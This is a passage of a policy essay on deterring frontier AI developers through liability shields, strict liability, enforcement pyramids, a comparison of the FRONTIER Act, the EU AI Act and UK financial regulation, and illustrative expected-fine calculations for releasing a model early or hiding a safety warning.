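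Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and competing bodies would discover better methods. He would have them oversee the whole company, because models change almost weekly and a rule tied to one model soon goes out of date. A private body could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law if they shared it directly. These are real advantages, and a voluntary scheme would meet less resistance than a compulsory one.

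The main objection is that the protection could be worth far more than the audit costs. Suppose the hypothetical developer expects to pay $200 million a year in misuse claims. A limited audit costs at most about $600,000, so the developer would save more than 300 times what the audit costs. It would have a strong incentive to find the most lenient certifier, and certifiers would have an incentive to be lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but the government would have to withdraw a popular certifier's authority to make them credible.

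Victims would also find it harder to get compensation. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital probably can't pay for the damage, and under this scheme the hospital couldn't recover the cost from a certified developer that had been careless. Courts would lose a source of evidence too, because lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents.

The protection would not have shielded OpenAI from a claim over the Hugging Face break-in, because no customer misused a model. Developers would also have little reason to join unless they feared lawsuits, so the scheme depends on strong liability law.

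A safer bargain would limit damages rather than abolish them, require at least a moderate-assurance audit, and remove the protection from any company that hid a safety objection. Brundage and colleagues, whose paper Ball contributed to, recommend legal protection for good-faith auditors and safety researchers, provided it leaves no gap in liability. This protection is easier to justify because it covers the people looking for faults.

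### What compensation law adds

Fines go to the government, while compensation goes to the people a model has harmed. Those people can also sue when a regulator prefers not to act.

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, wants strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models. It argues that victims can't prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that can't test or fix the model.

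That rule would not have helped Hugging Face, whose losses were far from catastrophic. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act might, because it would let people sue over hacking by AI agents (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). According to Stanciuc's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), the draft would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability law to AI, covering defective designs and failures to warn. The U.S. Attorney General, state attorneys general and private parties could all sue under the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

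The Trump administration also favours lawsuits over new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators liable for what they build. But Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted by Stanciuc, says existing law might hold nobody responsible when an AI agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. If the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of a regulator, Congress will probably need to change the law first.

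Even strict liability fails when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Friedman proposes in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that the other frontier developers jointly cover the excess. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, under a formula that might use computing power and AI revenue. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch its rivals and share safety tools with them.

American nuclear operators already have something similar. If an accident costs more than the operator's insurance covers, federal law makes every operator contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. Without a limit, a single careless company could bankrupt the careful ones.

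Friedman's proposal would get more money to victims, but it has weaknesses as a deterrent. The company that caused the disaster would pay no more than before, since it would already have lost everything. Its rivals would have a reason to stop it but no power to, and they would seldom see its internal warnings. A formula based on computing power and revenue would also charge a large, careful company more than a small, reckless one. Once auditors can produce reliable findings, those would be a better basis for setting each company's share.

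### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator with several sanctions has to decide which to use first. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, gives an influential answer in the form of an enforcement pyramid with six levels: persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, licence suspension, and licence revocation. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company resists, and comes back down if it cooperates. The pyramid narrows towards the top because the regulator should rarely need the harshest sanctions.

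Persuasion works in this theory because both sides know that sanctions can follow if it fails. Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that a regulator with only one drastic sanction is weak, because everyone knows it can't use that sanction for an ordinary breach.

The FRONTIER Act has some of this weakness, because it has few sanctions between daily fines that the largest developers could easily afford and suspending a model. A drafter could add an order to admit an embedded evaluator, a limit on new customers, a personal fine, and a temporary ban on training larger models. The training ban is a more credible threat than closing a company that thousands of businesses depend on, because customers could keep using the existing models.

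Escalating enforcement one level at a time is dangerous when the harm could be sudden and permanent. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) argues that a regulator facing a potentially catastrophic risk may need to go straight to the higher levels. The European Commission's preference for technical discussions suits a problem like a late document, but if a developer is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, officials should begin with an order to stop.

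### Three packages compared

The FRONTIER Act, the EU AI Act and British financial regulation each combine several of the tools.

| | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act | UK financial regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Developers' own frameworks, subject to a federal minimum | Legal duties, with a voluntary code for showing compliance | Binding rules |
| Regulator | Commerce Department, with emergency orders | AI Office, which can restrict or withdraw a model | PRA and FCA, which can withdraw a firm's permission to operate |
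| Company fine | Fixed maximum per day | Up to 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher | No statutory maximum |
| Independent auditor | Yearly compliance audit, plus an IVO for the largest developers | No compulsory yearly audit | Yearly financial audit, plus expert reviews on demand |
| Named officer | None | None | Senior managers |

The FRONTIER Act has the best arrangements for audits, because an IVO's most serious findings would go straight to the official who could suspend the model. Developers would have to register, but the Under Secretary would have no clear power to refuse or cancel a registration for poor safety, so registration would not work as a licence.

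The bill's criminal clause covers officers, because it applies to any "person" who wilfully breaches an emergency order or wilfully directs, induces or procures a breach. A chief executive who told engineers to keep a suspended model running could go to prison. The civil penalty of up to $10 million a day may also apply to individuals, because an order would bind anyone who knew about it and helped the developer continue. On its face, that includes the engineers who carried out the instruction.

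But the clause would not cover anything an executive did before an order was issued, or an executive's careless failure to notice that staff were breaching the order. The bill requires each developer to name a contact for government inquiries, but that person has no duty to prevent anything.

The EU's powers over AI are the widest already in force. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and a panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous one. The tools are most weakly connected inside the company, where the AI Act gives no individual a personal legal duty to answer the alert or the office's questions.

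The EU has separate compensation rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement a directive that extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

British financial regulation has all five tools, and they work well together. Auditors must tell the regulators if they find evidence of certain serious breaches. The regulators can also order an expert review of a firm, choose the expert themselves and make the firm pay, so the firm can't pick a friendly reviewer. A named manager is accountable for the area under review. When a bank fails, a compensation scheme pays depositors up to £120,000 each and can recover money through a levy on other firms, much as Friedman proposes for AI.

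The British system is slow, and it doesn't cover frontier developers as such. It also needs thousands of officials, though an AI regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise. An AI law should connect its tools the way the British system does, but with the FRONTIER Act's deadlines.

### The early release under all five tools

Suppose a legislature adopts the main drafting suggestions made so far. The auditor receives every written safety objection immediately and must refer any override to the regulator within three days. The named officer must send a signed answer to the regulator 30 days before a release. The regulator must reply to a referral within five days, and can delay a release for up to 90 days if important tests are unfinished.

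| Day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safety team | Sends its warning to management and the auditor |
| 2 | Named officer | Signs an answer saying that the tests can continue after the launch, and sends it to the regulator with the warning |
| 5 | Auditor | Refers the override to the regulator |
| 10 | Regulator | Replies in writing, asks for the test records and sets a hearing |
| 16 | Board committee | Answers the auditor's objections on the last day of the auditor's 14-day hold |
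| 24 | Regulator | Finds that important tests are unfinished and orders a delay until day 90 |
| 32 | Company | Would have been free to release the model without the order |
| 90 | Safety team | Finishes its work and withdraws the objection |

If the company obeys, nobody pays a penalty. The delay still costs it about $490 million in sales, and that money is wasted if the model was safe all along.

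Suppose instead that the company defies the order and releases the model on day 32. The regulator goes to court the next day, and a judge stops the sales on day 36. If the company's $2 billion gain would have built up evenly over 90 days, it has made about $89 million in those four days. A fine of four times that gain would be about $356 million. The company would almost certainly be fined, because the regulator only has to prove that it received the order and released the model. The officer who approved the release would face a separate case before the tribunal.

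### The expected cost of hiding the warning

A company that wants the full $2 billion would do better to hide the warning from the auditor and the regulator and release the model on day 0. Suppose, again for illustration, that under the full regime outsiders still have a 95 per cent chance of learning about the warning, because the auditor gets a copy automatically and employees can report safely. The authorities then have a 90 per cent chance of bringing a case, because the regulator has to answer every referral, and a 90 per cent chance of winning it, because the signed answer is missing. The probability of a fine is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.77.

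| Maximum fine | Expected fine at p = 0.3 | Expected fine at p = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million (FRONTIER Act, 90 days) | $27 million | $69 million |
| $600 million (EU AI Act) | $180 million | $462 million |
| $8 billion (four times the gain) | $2.4 billion | $6.2 billion |

Better detection more than doubles each expected fine, but under the two existing designs the expected fine is still less than a quarter of what the company gains. The smallest fine that would cancel the gain falls from $6.7 billion to about $2.6 billion.

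The officers' incentives also change. The salaried officer's expected penalty rises from about $10 million to $27 million, while the gain is $2 million. A founder with 10 per cent of the shares would face an expected fine of about $616 million against a gain of $200 million.

Most of this depends on the safety team's written warning. If fear of liability stops the team from writing it, there is nothing to copy to the auditor and no override to refer. Suppose the chance of outsiders learning of the problem then falls to 30 per cent. The probability of a fine drops to about 0.24, and the expected cost of even an $8 billion fine is $1.9 billion, slightly less than the gain. Protecting the people who write warnings may therefore matter more than adding a billion dollars to the fine.

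### Where the full regime still fails

A secret internal model is the hardest case. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report every three months, or on another agreed schedule, on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But developers would write these reports themselves and could leave a model out. If outsiders had a 5 per cent chance of discovering the model, the probability of a fine would be about 4 per cent, and the fine would have to be roughly $50 billion to cancel a $2 billion gain.

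Auditors could look for computing power that the company can't account for, and the regulator could compare the company's records with those of its chip and cloud suppliers. Rewards for informants would also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected in large cases. Even 1 per cent of an $8 billion fine would be $80 million, which would make it quite hard to keep a secret shared by dozens of engineers.

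A company might also move abroad. Moving its headquarters gains it little if it still wants American and European customers, since a law can apply to every model sold where the law is in force. But a developer could train a model in another country and use it only there, perhaps to do research for its next product. Regulators could then block sales of that product until the company opened its foreign records to an auditor. They would not have this leverage over a company that didn't need their market, or over one that had already published its weights.

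No regime can make a company pay in full for the largest disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The hypothetical developer, worth $300 billion, could pay less than 2 per cent of that. Five such developers could together pay about 9 per cent, and all of them would be bankrupt. Lawmakers should therefore require companies to get permission before making the few irreversible decisions that could cause such harm, even if other decisions need no permission.

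### What to build first

Developers and their customers can start without a new law. A company can promise not to release a model over its safety team's objection unless the board publishes its reasons, and a large customer can write that promise into a contract.

The first statute should give officials access to records, protect employees who report problems, and cover internal use of models. It should also include an emergency power to halt a model, with short deadlines for both officials and companies. A duty on a named officer can come at the same time, because a tribunal can judge whether an officer ignored a written warning even if experts have not yet agreed on how to measure a model's safety.

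Compulsory compliance audits can follow quickly. Adequacy assessments need more time because the regulator first has to license assessors and repeat some of their tests. Lawmakers should set high maximum fines from the start but reserve them for deliberate breaches until the standards are clearer.

Any protection from lawsuits should come last, after audits have shown that they can find serious faults. State rules should also stay in force until their federal replacements are working. The July text of the FRONTIER Act reverses this order, because it would displace state laws at once, while the first IVO report might not appear for two years.

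### Obstacles in December 2026

From January, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats will have to win over at least four Republicans as well as the president. Of the three speakers at the debate Keith describes, two doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year, while the third, Schruers, expected some federal action in that time but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

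The White House has opposed even modest state rules. In February it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

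Supporters of a federal law also disagree about who should be able to stop a model. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model only with a judge's approval. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). A judge would be a useful check on an administration that wanted to punish a company for political reasons. To limit delay, the law could let officials halt a model for a few days while the judge considered the case.

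Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including California's, although the company wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. It is debatable whether the draft is strong enough to meet that condition.

Personal penalties are likely to divide lawmakers as well. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. If the bill treats junior engineers as harshly as the executives who instruct them, it could frighten engineers out of making the reports that the other tools depend on.

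States may move sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and California could adopt most of these measures for the developers based there. But a December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and Congress could still override them. A company that expects a California duty to disappear within a year or two has less reason to build its procedures around it.
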